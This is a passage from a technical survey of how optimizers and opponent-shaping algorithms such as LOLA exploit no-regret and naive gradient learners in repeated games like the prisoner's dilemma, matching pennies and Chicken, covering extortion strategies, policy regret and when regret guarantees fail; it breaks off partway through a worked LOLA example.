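In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a no-regret learner ends up defecting in almost every round, because defecting pays more whatever the opponent does in that round. An optimizer playing against it can therefore average at most −2 per round in the long run, which it can secure by always defecting. Promises and threats don't help, because external regret is calculated with the opponent's moves held fixed.

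This direct argument is useful because Deng and colleagues assume that none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated, but cooperation is dominated in the prisoner's dilemma. It also shows how much the prediction depends on playing many rounds. Under the regret bound that Hartline gives for a variant of Multiplicative Weights, adjusted for payoffs between −3 and 0, the learner cooperates in at most 5% of 10,000 rounds, and the optimizer averages at most −1.90. Over 100 rounds, the same bound allows the learner to cooperate half the time, which would let the optimizer average −1 (own arithmetic).

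### The prisoner's dilemma, one policy at a time

Now suppose the learner chooses a memory-one policy for each episode. Cooperation can then be worthwhile, as the tit-for-tat example showed. For simplicity, assume at first that episodes are very long and all rounds count equally.

With the payoffs used here, a player who cooperates gives up 1 point and gives the other player 2. If the learner cooperates in a share $q$ of the rounds and the optimizer in a share $x$, their average payoffs are

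$$u_L = -2 - q + 2x, \qquad u_O = -2 - x + 2q.$$

The learner can get at least −2 by always defecting, so its best response to any policy must earn it at least that much. This requires $x \ge q/2$, and the optimizer then earns at most $-2 + 1.5q$, which is at most −0.5. The optimizer gets exactly −0.5 when the learner always cooperates and the optimizer cooperates half the time. In half of the rounds, both players then cooperate and get −1 each. In the other half, only the learner cooperates, so the learner gets −3 and the optimizer gets 0.

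To get close to −0.5, the optimizer can commit to a simple policy. After a round in which the learner cooperated, it cooperates with probability $c$. After a round in which the learner defected, it defects. The optimizer's share of cooperation is then $x = cq$, and the learner earns

$$u_L = -2 + (2c-1)\,q.$$

When $c$ is above 1/2, the learner does best by always cooperating, and the optimizer earns $-c$. The Stackelberg value of the policy game is therefore −0.5 (own arithmetic). At $c = 1/2$ the learner is indifferent, so to avoid relying on a favourable tie-break, the optimizer must keep $c$ slightly above 1/2 and earn slightly less than −0.5.

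The optimizer can't beat this value by changing its policy from episode to episode, even if the learner is mean-based. Always defecting would have earned the learner at least −2 per round in every episode, so a no-regret learner averages at least −2 in the long run. The two payoff equations also hold for averages over many episodes, so the optimizer averages at most −0.5. Building up a misleading record, as in the Top–Bottom game, therefore gains it nothing extra here. The general ceilings don't establish this limit, because the game isn't constant-sum and the learner has far more than two policies.

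### Extortion strategies

The policy just described is an extortion strategy. William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012 that a player with a memory-one policy can force a linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. Chen and Zinger (2014), in *The Robustness of Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, call all policies with this property zero-determinant strategies, after the determinants in the formula for the payoffs. An extortion strategy with ratio $k$ enforces

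$$u_O + 2 = k\,(u_L + 2),$$

so for every point that the learner gains over mutual defection, the extortioner gains $k$.

Under the policy above, the optimizer gains $(2-c)\,q$ over mutual defection and the learner gains $(2c-1)\,q$. The ratio of the two gains doesn't depend on $q$. Setting it equal to $k$ gives $c = (k+2)/(2k+1)$, so against a learner that always cooperates the payoffs are

$$u_O = -\frac{k+2}{2k+1}, \qquad u_L = -2 + \frac{3}{2k+1}.$$

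Chen and Zinger's general formula gives the same result for these payoffs (own arithmetic).

| Ratio $k$ | Chance that the extortioner returns cooperation | Extortioner earns | Learner earns | Learner's gain over always defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.714 | −0.714 | −1.571 | 0.429 |
| 10 | 0.571 | −0.571 | −1.857 | 0.143 |
| Limit as $k$ grows | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 | 0 |

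With a ratio of 1, the policy amounts to tit-for-tat. As the ratio rises, the extortioner's payoff approaches −0.5, but the learner has less reason to cooperate. A high ratio therefore depends on the learner responding to small differences in payoff. Suppose the learner's average regret in the policy game is 0.03 per round. A ratio of 10 guarantees the extortioner only −0.87, because the learner can defect in 21% of the rounds without exceeding that regret. The best ratio is 4.5, which guarantees −0.785 (own arithmetic).

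Many policies enforce the same ratio. In Chen and Zinger's general form, the extortioner's probabilities of cooperating depend on a further number $\varphi$. For the payoffs used here they are:

| Previous round | Probability that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | $1 - \varphi(k-1)$ |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | $1 - \varphi(2k+1)$ |
| Only the learner cooperated | $\varphi(k+2)$ |
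| Both defected | 0 |

The largest value of $\varphi$ is $1/(2k+1)$, which gives the simple policy above. With smaller values, the extortioner reacts less sharply to the learner's last move. For a ratio of 3 and half the largest $\varphi$, it cooperates half the time after being exploited, but only 36% of the time after exploiting the learner. An extortioner never cooperates after mutual defection, whatever the value of $\varphi$, so the learner has to cooperate first and accept −3 for that round to get out of it.

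Lu and colleagues point out that a learner can always get −2 by blindly defecting, so extortion alone can't push it lower. Yet their shaper earned −0.51 while holding a naive learner to −2.14. They also note that if a learner knew its opponent could change policy, it could in principle overcome extortion by refusing to cooperate until the extortioner offered better terms. This would require planning for the opponent's reaction, which a learner in the sense used here doesn't do.

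### Does an adapting learner give in?

The payoffs in the table assume that the learner ends up cooperating fully. A learner that improves its policy in small steps might instead get stuck at a policy that only a large change would improve. Press and Dyson conjectured that a learner facing an extortioner can always reach the highest payoff available to it by some path of steady improvement. Chen and Zinger proved that every path of steady improvement leads to that payoff.

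In Chen and Zinger's theorem, an adapting path is a smooth path through the learner's four probabilities of cooperating along which its payoff keeps rising. It can end only where the payoff can't rise any further. The theorem covers every game in which the payoffs for defecting against a cooperator and for cooperating with a defector add up to more than twice the mutual-defection payoff and less than twice the mutual-cooperation payoff. Here the sum is −3, between −4 and −2. *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* (2021) shows that the result can fail outside this range.

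The proof uses the derivative of the extortioner's payoff with respect to any one of the learner's four cooperation probabilities. Up to a positive multiple, this derivative is a product of factors, each linear in every one of the other three probabilities. Each factor therefore reaches its minimum at a point where those three probabilities are all 0 or 1, and no factor is negative at any of these points. More cooperation by the learner never lowers the extortioner's payoff, and it never lowers the learner's payoff either, because the two rise together.

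The theorem establishes where the learner ends up but not how many updates it needs. Chen and Zinger assume that the learner's speed doesn't fade to zero, but a naive learner takes smaller steps where its payoff changes more slowly. For example, a learner might adjust only one number, its probability of cooperating, which is the same in every round. Against the simple extortion policy, its payoff rises by $3/(2k+1)$ per unit of that probability. With a ratio $k$ of 10, it therefore learns to cooperate one seventh as fast as it would against tit-for-tat (own arithmetic). The theorem also assumes that the extortioner never changes its policy, while a shaper can start with a low ratio and raise it later.

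### Discounting and the opening move

The regret theorems apply to undiscounted payoff totals, while Foerster and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma uses a discount factor of 0.96. With that discounting, the first 25 rounds account for 64% of an episode's score (own arithmetic). A learner that chose single moves and started over in each episode would have little time to learn before most of the score was determined.

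The policy game avoids this problem because a whole episode counts as one move, and its discounted score is the payoff. The two payoff equations still hold if $q$ and $x$ are discounted shares, in which early rounds count for more. Always defecting still guarantees the learner at least −2, so the most the optimizer can get in the long run is still −0.5.

Discounting changes the policy that an extortioner needs. The extortioner's opening move now counts for 4% of the score, and the learner can't influence it. To keep the ratio exact, the extortioner has to open with defection and raise the probability of returning later cooperation from $c$ to $c/0.96$. For a ratio of 3, the probability rises from 0.714 to 0.744. Since the probability can't exceed 1, ratios below about 1.13 are no longer possible. With a discount factor of 1/2 or less, no extortion strategy exists, but 0.96 is well above that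 limit (own arithmetic). Chen and Zinger's theorem about adapting learners covers only undiscounted payoffs, as *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (2021) points out.

If the optimizer opens with cooperation instead, a learner that always defects scores at least −1.92 rather than −2. The learner must then receive at least −1.92, which lowers the optimizer's maximum payoff to −0.54 (own arithmetic). The optimizer's opening move therefore shifts the benchmark by at most 0.04.

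### Matching pennies and Chicken

In matching pennies, both players choose heads or tails. One wins a point from the other if the choices match and loses a point if they differ. The game is constant-sum with a Stackelberg value of 0, so the upper bound that Deng and colleagues proved for such games implies that the optimizer can't average more than 0 in the long run. The same limit holds when the players choose policies, with or without discounting, because a learner that tosses a fair coin in every round averages 0 against any policy.

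If an optimizer averages, say, 0.1 in matching pennies, the learner's average regret must be at least 0.1, since flipping a fair coin would have earned it 0. The learner's algorithm may still be no-regret, because its average regret only has to approach zero as the number of rounds grows. Over 100 rounds, Hartline's bound allows a learner that chooses single moves an average regret of up to 0.33 (own arithmetic).

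Chicken models two drivers heading toward each other. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, the one who swerves gets −1 and the other gets 1. If both go straight, each gets −100. An optimizer that commits to going straight leaves the learner a choice between −1 and −100, so the learner swerves and the optimizer gets 1. No outcome gives the optimizer more than 1, so the benchmark is 1 whether the learner chooses moves or policies.

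The optimizer may lose a lot before the learner gives way. Against a learner that uses Multiplicative Weights on payoffs rescaled to between 0 and 1, an optimizer that always goes straight would crash about 85 times in 10,000 rounds and average 0.14. Over a million rounds, it would average 0.91. In an episode with a discount factor of 0.96, one crash in the first round lowers the optimizer's score from 1 to about −3 (own arithmetic).

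The long-run benchmarks for an optimizer facing a no-regret learner are therefore:

| Game | Learner chooses single moves | Learner chooses policies |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −2 | −0.5 |
| Matching pennies | 0 | 0 |
| Chicken | 1 | 1 |

### Policy regret

One can also account for the opponent's reactions while still treating each round's move as the learner's action. This requires a different measure of regret. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, write the learner's payoff in round $t$ as $u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$, a function of all its moves so far, because the opponent may have reacted to any of them. External regret replaces only the current move and leaves the earlier ones in place. For policy regret, one supposes that the learner had played the same action $a$ from the start and that the opponent had reacted to that. If $U(a)$ is the total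 that the learner would then have earned, and $U$ is the total that it really earned, policy regret is

$$\max_a U(a) - \mathbb{E}[U].$$

The earlier example of 100 rounds against tit-for-tat shows the difference (own arithmetic).

| Learner's play | Learner earns in total | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | −100 | 100 | 0 |
| Alternates, cooperating first | −148 | 50 | 48 |
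| Always defects | −198 | 0 | 98 |

Against tit-for-tat, each additional time the learner cooperates before the last round raises its external regret by 1 and lowers its policy regret by 1. The two regrets add up to 100 if the learner cooperates in the last round and 98 otherwise, so it can't keep both low. Only low policy regret leads it to cooperate.

Arora and colleagues proved that such conflicts exist with an opponent of their own design. If the learner's previous two actions were the same, it gets 1/2 for repeating that action and 1 for switching. If they differed, it gets 0. Always playing the same action earns the most in the long run, but the learner would have earned twice as much in any single round by switching. It can keep its external regret low only by earning almost nothing.

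Arora and colleagues also showed that the conflict between the two kinds of regret disappears when both players use stable no-regret algorithms, meaning algorithms whose choices barely change if the opponent's last few moves are altered. Multiplicative Weights is stable, but tit-for-tat is not, because it reacts fully to the last move. This result doesn't guarantee cooperation. Two Multiplicative Weights players who end up defecting against each other still have low regret of both kinds, because policy regret, as Arora and colleagues define it for games, is measured by changing only the learner's most recent moves, and a stable opponent hardly reacts to those.

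Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, object that requiring opponents to be so insensitive to recent play rules out much of what makes them adaptive. They also object to a benchmark of only fixed actions, and instead use benchmark strategies that can respond to the history of play and change over time. Two tit-for-tat players then have low regret, although their external regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Liu and colleagues also show that a learner can't keep its regret low in general without limits on the memory of the opponent and the benchmark strategies.

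A learner can achieve low policy regret by repeating each action for longer than the opponent's memory, a method that Arora and colleagues trace to work from 2012. Suppose a learner facing tit-for-tat changes its action only every 10 rounds. A block of cooperation after a block of defection averages −1.2 per round, and a block of defection after a block of cooperation averages −1.8 (own arithmetic). Comparing whole blocks therefore favours cooperation, although defection would have scored higher in every round taken alone. Episodes in the policy game serve the same purpose, because they are long enough for the learner's score to include the opponent's replies.

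*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) extended policy regret to games in which the situation changes with the players' moves and the learner chooses a whole policy for each episode. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, allows for players who see only part of the situation and defines

$$PR(T) = \max_{\pi^*} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ V^{\pi^*}\!\big(R_\infty(\pi^*)\big) - V^{\pi^t}(g^t) \right].$$

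Here $\pi^t$ and $g^t$ are the learner's and the opponent's policies in episode $t$, and $V$ is the learner's expected return. $R_\infty(\pi^*)$ is the policy the opponent settles on if the learner keeps playing $\pi^*$. Arora gives an algorithm whose policy regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, and proves that no algorithm can make it grow more slowly in general. The algorithm keeps one policy for a stretch of episodes but drops it early if the data contradict the opponent model used to choose it.

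The result requires the opponent to respond to the learner's last few policies by a fixed rule, or at least to give older policies rapidly shrinking weight. Small changes in the learner's policy must also change the response only slightly. A shaper needn't satisfy these conditions. In the matrix games, Lu and colleagues' shaper chooses its next policy based on both players' last policies. Its own last policy may reflect much earlier events, so its memory can in effect reach back to the start of the learning run.

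Low policy regret also doesn't protect a learner from extortion. If the extortioner never changes its policy, the best fixed policy against it is to cooperate fully, so a learner that minimizes policy regret over whole policies ends up cooperating. Low policy regret guarantees the learner at least what it would have earned by always defecting, which is −2 in the prisoner's dilemma, so the upper bound on the optimizer's payoff is still −0.5.

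## Whether naive learners are no-regret learners

A naive learner is a no-regret learner only in simple cases. The no-regret guarantee holds if the learner chooses single actions and adjusts their probabilities directly. If it adjusts logits instead, as most programs do, the guarantee holds with two actions but can fail with three. A learner that adjusts a memory-one policy can have high regret whether it adjusts probabilities or logits, even against an opponent whose strategy never changes.

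### Gradient ascent on the probabilities of actions

Suppose the learner's parameters are the probabilities $y$ of its actions. Its expected payoff is then linear in $y$, and the gradient is the list $u_t$ of what each action would have paid in round $t$. The learner updates

$$y_{t+1} = \Pi\,(y_t + \delta\, u_t),$$

where $\delta$ is the step size and $\Pi$ replaces the result with the nearest list of probabilities that are non-negative and add up to 1. Zinkevich (2003), in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*, showed that this method is no-regret in repeated games. His theorem covers any sequence of convex costs (or concave payoffs) that the learner sees after each choice. Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan (2004), in *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting*, restate the bound: after $n$ rounds, regret is of order $\sqrt{n}$.

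An optimizer can therefore count on nearly its Stackelberg value against such a learner. It can't get more in the long run with two actions, but it sometimes can with three. Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos give an example in *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (2026) and repeat it in *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026). Both papers are mainly about players with limited budgets, but the game in this example has no budgets. The learner's payoff is first in each cell.

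| | Optimizer plays 1 | Optimizer plays 2 | Optimizer plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner plays 1 | 0, 1 | 1/2, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Learner plays 2 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1/2, 0 |
| Learner plays 3 | 1/2, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

The optimizer earns 1 when the two choices match. The learner's best response to 1 is 2, its best response to 2 is 3, and its best response to 3 is 1. If the optimizer plays an action more than a third of the time, that action is not a best response for the learner, so the Stackelberg value is 1/3.

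Suppose the learner is certain to play 1, and the optimizer also plays 1. The learner's payoffs are then 0 for action 1, 1 for action 2 and 1/2 for action 3. The projection subtracts $\delta/2$ from every probability, which exactly cancels the increase for action 3. So each round moves $\delta/2$ of probability from action 1 to action 2, and action 3 stays at zero. The full move takes $2/\delta$ rounds, during which the probability of a match falls evenly from 1 to 0, so the optimizer's average payoff is 1/2. Once the learner is certain to play 2, the optimizer switches to 2, and the pattern repeats as the learner moves to 3 and then back to 1.

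In a simulation of 100,000 rounds with $\delta = 1/\sqrt{T}$, Fikioris and colleagues found that each of these moves took 633 rounds. The optimizer averaged 0.498 per round and the learner averaged 0.502. The learner's best fixed action would have earned 0.503 per round, so its external regret was close to zero.

The learner isn't slow to adapt, either. Its regret on any interval of play, even against the action that was best in that interval, is at most

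$$\frac{1}{\delta} + \frac{5\delta}{8}\,|I|,$$

where $|I|$ is the number of rounds in the interval. On each move between two corners, it loses about $1/\delta$ compared with switching at once, or 316 points in the simulation. That is nearly all that the bound allows, and the optimizer can impose this loss again on every move (own arithmetic).

The learner's loss appears as swap regret. Half of the learner's plays of action 1 come while the optimizer plays action 1 and half while it plays action 3, so they earn 1/2 on average. Action 2 would have earned 3/4 in the same rounds, so the learner's swap regret is 1/4 per round. In this game, the constant $C$ in Hartline's bound is 2/3, so the bound allows the optimizer to gain at most 1/6 over the Stackelberg value. The optimizer gains exactly this much, since it earns 1/2 and the Stackelberg value is 1/3 (own arithmetic).

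*Proximal Regret and Proximal Correlated Equilibria* (2025) shows that projected gradient ascent keeps proximal regret low, which is a stronger guarantee than low external regret but a weaker one than low swap regret. Proximal regret compares what the learner earned with what it would have earned under a certain family of small or large shifts in its probabilities, which includes switching to one fixed action throughout. The corner-switching game shows that low proximal regret still does not prevent an optimizer from earning more than its Stackelberg value.

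The gradient learner isn't mean-based, and it also defeats one of the plans that work against mean-based learners. In Deng and colleagues' Top–Bottom game, it plays Left with certainty after 500 rounds of Top. When the optimizer switches to Bottom, the learner moves straight to Mid in about 32 rounds, although Mid's total payoff is still hundreds of points behind. It never plays Right, so the optimizer loses 2 per round instead of gaining 2 (own arithmetic, for a step size of $1/\sqrt{1000}$). An optimizer therefore needs to know which rule the learner follows.

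### Gradient ascent on logits

Few programs use the projection. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, describe the softmax as the most common choice: the learner stores a number for each action, called a logit, and plays each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. With two actions, one number $x$ is enough, and the first action has probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Following the gradient gives

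$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \delta\, p\,(1-p)\,(u_{1,t} - u_{2,t}).$$

Multiplicative Weights, written in the same form, is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \varepsilon\,(u_{1,t} - u_{2,t}).$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at even odds and 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$, so the same payoff difference moves the logit about 25 times less. The table shows how long each learner takes to return to even odds once the other action's payoff becomes 1 higher, with both step sizes at 0.1 (own arithmetic).

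| Starting probability | Factor $p(1-p)$ | Rounds for the logit gradient | Rounds for Multiplicative Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 130 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 1,080 | 46 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 10,100 | 69 |

This looks like an obvious weakness, but with two actions it doesn't cause lasting regret. The learner is just as slow to reach near-certainty as to leave it. Suppose it starts at even odds. Each round changes the quantity $x - e^{-x}$ by $\delta$ times that round's regret for not having played the first action, apart from a small error. Summing over all rounds gives

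$$\text{Reg}_1 \approx \frac{x_T + 1 - e^{-x_T}}{\delta},$$

plus an error of at most about $0.05\,\delta T$ if payoffs differ by no more than 1. The logit grows only with the logarithm of the first action's lead, so a step size of about $1/\sqrt{T}$ makes the average regret go to zero. With $\delta = 0.1$, it is at most about 0.013 per round over 10,000 rounds. In the limit of small steps, the learner's next choice also depends only on the difference between the two totals, so it is mean-based (own derivation). A learner that starts out nearly certain is worse off. If the first action starts at $p = 0.01$, waiting for it to become likely can cost about $100/\delta$ in regret.

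Hennes and colleagues tested the same rule in matching pennies against an opponent that played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The learner won a round by matching the opponent, and it observed the payoff each action would have given. Always playing tails would have averaged 0.2 per round. With the step size tuned separately for each game length, the logit learner's regret grew roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, the same order as the best possible guarantee, while the regret of Multiplicative Weights (called Hedge in the paper) stayed nearly constant.

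The learner was then given a third action that a sensible player would ignore, because it forfeits the round and always gives a payoff of −1. Multiplicative Weights still had constant regret, but the logit learner's regret now grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

The general update rule explains the change. If $\pi_t(a)$ is the probability of action $a$ and $\bar u_t$ is the learner's expected payoff, the logit of $a$ becomes

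$$y_{t+1}(a) = y_t(a) + \delta\,\pi_t(a)\,\big(u_t(a) - \bar u_t\big).$$

Suppose the learner plays heads almost always, and tails and forfeiting each with a small probability $q$. While the opponent plays heads, the logit of heads rises by about $4\delta q$ per round and that of tails falls by $2\delta q$, so the gap between them widens by $6\delta q$. After the opponent switches to tails, the logit of heads falls by only $2\delta q$ per round, because forfeiting now does as badly as heads and no longer pulls the average payoff below that of heads. The logit of tails rises by $2\delta q$, so the gap narrows by $4\delta q$.

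Closing the gap therefore takes one and a half times as long as opening it. The opponent played heads for 40% of the game, so the learner needs the remaining 60% to get back to even odds between heads and tails. It averages about −0.2 per round, which is 0.4 less than it would have earned from always playing tails. A different step size doesn't help, since it changes the speed of both stages equally. These figures are my own arithmetic and apply to long games in which the learner comes close to playing one side with certainty.

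So a logit learner with three actions isn't a no-regret learner, even when it observes every payoff exactly. The opponent in this example also exceeds the upper bound for constant-sum games, earning 0.2 per round with a schedule fixed in advance, while its Stackelberg value is 0.

### What removing the factor achieves

Hennes and colleagues propose changing one line of the algorithm to remove the factor $\pi_t(a)$, which gives Neural Replicator Dynamics (NeuRD). When the learner faces a single situation, stores a separate logit for each action and sees all payoffs, NeuRD is the same algorithm as Multiplicative Weights and has the same regret guarantee. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library for learning in games, also notes that earlier work linked policy gradients to regret minimization through Zinkevich's method, but that this link requires a projection step that softmax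 learners don't perform.

The guarantee also extends to games with several moves. If the learner runs NeuRD separately in each situation that it can tell apart, and weights each update by how likely the other players' moves were to lead there, its regret against any fixed policy after $T$ updates is at most

$$|S|\,\Delta\,\sqrt{2T \ln |A|},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of situations, $\Delta$ is the range of payoffs and $|A|$ is the largest number of actions in any situation. This holds however the other players act. But games must have a finite length, and the learner must never forget anything it has observed. A memory-one policy forgets everything before the last round, so the bound doesn't cover the learners in the prisoner's dilemma experiments, even if they switched to NeuRD.

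In tests on rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs, the average policy of NeuRD players approached a Nash equilibrium, while the average policy of logit-gradient players stopped improving short of one. When the experimenters changed the payoffs every 1,000 updates without resetting the policies, NeuRD players adjusted each time, and logit-gradient players again stopped improving. In a small version of poker, NeuRD also got closer to equilibrium than the logit gradient did, and did so faster.

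The older rule, the logit gradient, has advantages when the environment doesn't change. In practice a learner usually sees only the payoff of the action it took, so it has to correct for how rarely it tries some actions. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*, show that this correction cancels in the logit gradient but not in NeuRD. In NeuRD, an action with a 1% chance of being chosen gets 100 times the weight when it is chosen, which makes the updates noisier. In two single-player tasks, catching a falling ball and balancing a pole, the plain logit gradient did as well as or better than the versions of NeuRD they tried. A researcher who picks a standard algorithm for a naive learner therefore gets one suited to a stable environment, but a shaper's opponent faces a changing one.

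Neither rule makes the learner impossible to steer. *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (Zhang, Du and Dong, 2026) studies a family of learners that includes Multiplicative Weights in the limit of small steps. These learners never reach a corner, where one action has all the probability, in finite time, so an optimizer can't rely on waiting for one. But it can steer a single learner to any mix that gives every action some probability if some mix of all the optimizer's own actions makes the learner indifferent, and varying that mix can favour any of the learner's actions over the others. The corner-switching game meets both conditions. The prisoner's dilemma played one move at a time doesn't, because defecting always earns the learner one more point (own application of the criterion).

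In the corner-switching game, the optimizer also benefits from steering a learner that always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far. The optimizer can play actions 1, 2 and 3 in three blocks of equal length. It earns almost nothing in the first block, 1/2 per round in the second and 1 per round in the third. The learner's totals are then equal again. The optimizer's average is 1/2 per round, the same as against projected gradient ascent (own arithmetic).

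### Memory-one policies

The learners in the matrix-game experiments choose memory-one policies. A policy's payoff is no longer linear in its probabilities, because each probability also affects how often the other situations come up. According to *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* (2019), the long-run payoff of a memory-one policy against a memory-one opponent is a ratio of two quadratic expressions in the policy's four probabilities. Zinkevich's theorem requires a concave payoff, and such a ratio need not be concave.

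Take a learner facing tit-for-tat, with the discount factor of 0.96. It cooperates with probability $a$ on the opening move and after mutual cooperation, and defects otherwise. Once it has defected, both players defect forever. Its score is

$$V(a) = -\,\frac{1.92 - 1.88\,a}{1 - 0.96\,a}.$$

| $a$ | Score | Slope in $a$ | Slope in the logit of $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.92 | 0.045 | 0.004 |
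| 0.5 | −1.88 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | −1.68 | 2.0 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | −1.19 | 15 | 0.15 |

Most of the gain from cooperating comes near full cooperation, because cooperation has to last many rounds to pay off (own arithmetic). The proof of the standard guarantee uses the gradient to bound how much more the learner could gain. This works for a concave payoff because its tangent line never lies below the curve. Here the tangent line does fall below the curve. At $a = 0.5$, it gives a gain of 0.07 from moving to full cooperation, while the true gain is 0.88.

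In this example the slope at least points the right way, but with other opponents it doesn't. One such opponent opens with defection, always cooperates after mutual cooperation, cooperates with probability 0.2 after a round in which only the learner cooperated, and otherwise defects. A learner that always cooperates scores −1.34 against it, because the opponent sooner or later cooperates and then keeps doing so. A learner that always defects scores −2. But if the defecting learner cooperates once, it loses 1 point and regains only 0.38 on average in the next round.

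A projected gradient learner that starts close enough to always defecting therefore lowers its probabilities of cooperating until it never cooperates. Its choices after mutual cooperation then have no effect on its return, so the gradient doesn't change them. It keeps scoring −2, with a regret of at least 0.66 per episode against an opponent that never changes its policy (own example). A logit learner's probabilities of cooperating don't quite reach zero, but they hardly change once they are close.

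Naive learners with memory-one policies are therefore not no-regret learners in the policy game, and even the floor on the optimizer's payoff isn't guaranteed. If the optimizer commits to a policy whose best response is good for the optimizer, the learner may never reach that response. For extortion strategies, Chen and Zinger's theorem rules out this failure when payoffs are undiscounted.

### PPO

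In larger games, experimenters train naive learners with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The learner plays a batch of episodes, estimates how much better or worse each move turned out than expected, and takes several gradient steps toward the better ones. PPO stops pushing a move's probability further in one direction once it has risen or fallen by a set proportion, often 20%, since the batch was collected.

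This limit restricts each update, but it doesn't guarantee low regret. It also affects how fast a PPO learner can move away from a nearly certain choice. If each update raises the probability of a move by at most 20%, going from 1% to 50% takes at least 22 updates (own arithmetic). Multiplicative Weights also changes small probabilities by a factor at each step, so in this respect PPO may be closer to it than to the plain logit gradient. How close depends on how often the learner tries the rare move and how the program scales its gradient steps.

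Natural policy gradient, a related method, rescales each step according to how much it changes the learner's probabilities. In a single situation, this removes the slowdown, as NeuRD does. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) bounds the method's regret over many episodes in which the rewards may change arbitrarily. The bound assumes that the rewards don't depend on the learner's past actions, but a shaper chooses its behaviour in response to them. When a shaper changes its policy, it changes both the rewards and the situations that the learner's moves lead to. PPO only approximates natural policy gradient, usually with a neural network that shares parameters across situations.

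The memory-one example gives a more direct reason to doubt that PPO is no-regret in the policy game. The learner gets stuck there because of how its return depends on its policy, so changing its step size doesn't help. In the batches of a PPO learner that almost always defects, cooperating would also lower its return, apart from chance runs of cooperation. How much regret PPO learners have in the games that experimenters use still has to be estimated from their payoffs.

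### Which theorems carry over

The table applies the main theorems to each kind of learner.

| Learner | Optimizer gets at least its Stackelberg value | Optimizer gets no more than that | Plans for mean-based learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient, single actions | Applies | Applies with two actions or in constant-sum games | Don't apply |
| Logit gradient, two actions | Applies for small steps | Applies for small steps | Apply for small steps, but gain nothing extra |
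| Logit gradient, three or more actions | By analogy | Doesn't apply | By analogy |
| Naive learner with a memory-one policy | By analogy, for extortion strategies | Doesn't apply | Don't apply |
| PPO | By analogy | Doesn't apply | Don't apply |

The floor carries over by analogy to the logit gradient with three or more actions, because the logit of the best action rises in every round against an unchanging opponent. The learner therefore moves toward its best response, though possibly very slowly.

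The lack of an upper limit on the shaper's payoff matters most for the experiments. The long-run limits of −0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0 in matching pennies assume that the learner does at least as well as its best fixed policy. A naive learner with a memory-one policy may do worse, as one did when it earned −2.14 against Lu and colleagues' shaper. A shaper could therefore exceed either limit without contradicting any theorem. In Chicken, the limit of 1 holds against every learner because it is the highest payoff in the game.

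## Experiments with shapers that look one learning step ahead

LOLA plans for only one update of its opponent. Against naive learners, its payoffs were close to the long-run benchmarks in matching pennies and Chicken but much lower in the prisoner's dilemma, where the learner cooperated too rarely. Later algorithms fix several faults in LOLA, but most of them concern play between shapers.

### How LOLA works out its update

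Let $\phi$ be LOLA's parameters and $\theta$ the learner's, and let $V_O$ and $V_L$ be their returns. Foerster and colleagues assume that the learner is about to take one naive step,

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\nabla_\theta V_L(\phi,\theta),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. LOLA tries to raise $V_O(\phi,\theta+\Delta\theta)$, its return after that step, instead of its current return. If the step is small, a first-order expansion gives

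$$V_O(\phi,\theta+\Delta\theta) \approx V_O(\phi,\theta) + (\Delta\theta)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta V_O(\phi,\theta).$$

LOLA's parameters affect three things on the right-hand side: its current return, the learner's step $\Delta\theta$, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta V_O$. Foerster and colleagues differentiate through the current return and the learner's step but treat $\nabla_\theta V_O$ as constant. LOLA's update is then

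$$\phi_{i+1} = \phi_i + \delta\,\nabla_\phi V_O + \delta\eta\,(\nabla_\theta V_O)^{\top}\,\nabla_\phi\nabla_\theta V_L.$$

Without the last term, this would be a naive learner's update. The last term moves LOLA toward policies that make the learner's next step more useful to LOLA. Computing this term requires a lot of information about the learner.

| Factor | What it measures | What LOLA has to know |
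|---|---|---|
| $\nabla_\phi V_O$ | How LOLA's policy affects its own return | Its own payoffs and the learner's current policy |
| $\nabla_\theta V_O$ | Which changes in the learner's policy would help LOLA | The same, and how the learner's parameters determine its policy |
| $\nabla_\phi\nabla_\theta V_L$ | How LOLA's policy changes the direction of the learner's step | The learner's payoffs, and that it follows its gradient |
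| $\eta$ | The size of the learner's step | The learner's step size |

If LOLA has no access to the learner's parameters, it can fit a model of the learner's policy to the learner's observed actions and use the model's parameters instead.

### One update by hand

A simplified prisoner's dilemma, in which each player adjusts a single number, shows how the extra term works. The learner cooperates with probability $q$ in every round. LOLA follows the same rule as the simple extortion policy, returning cooperation with probability $c$. In very long episodes the returns are again

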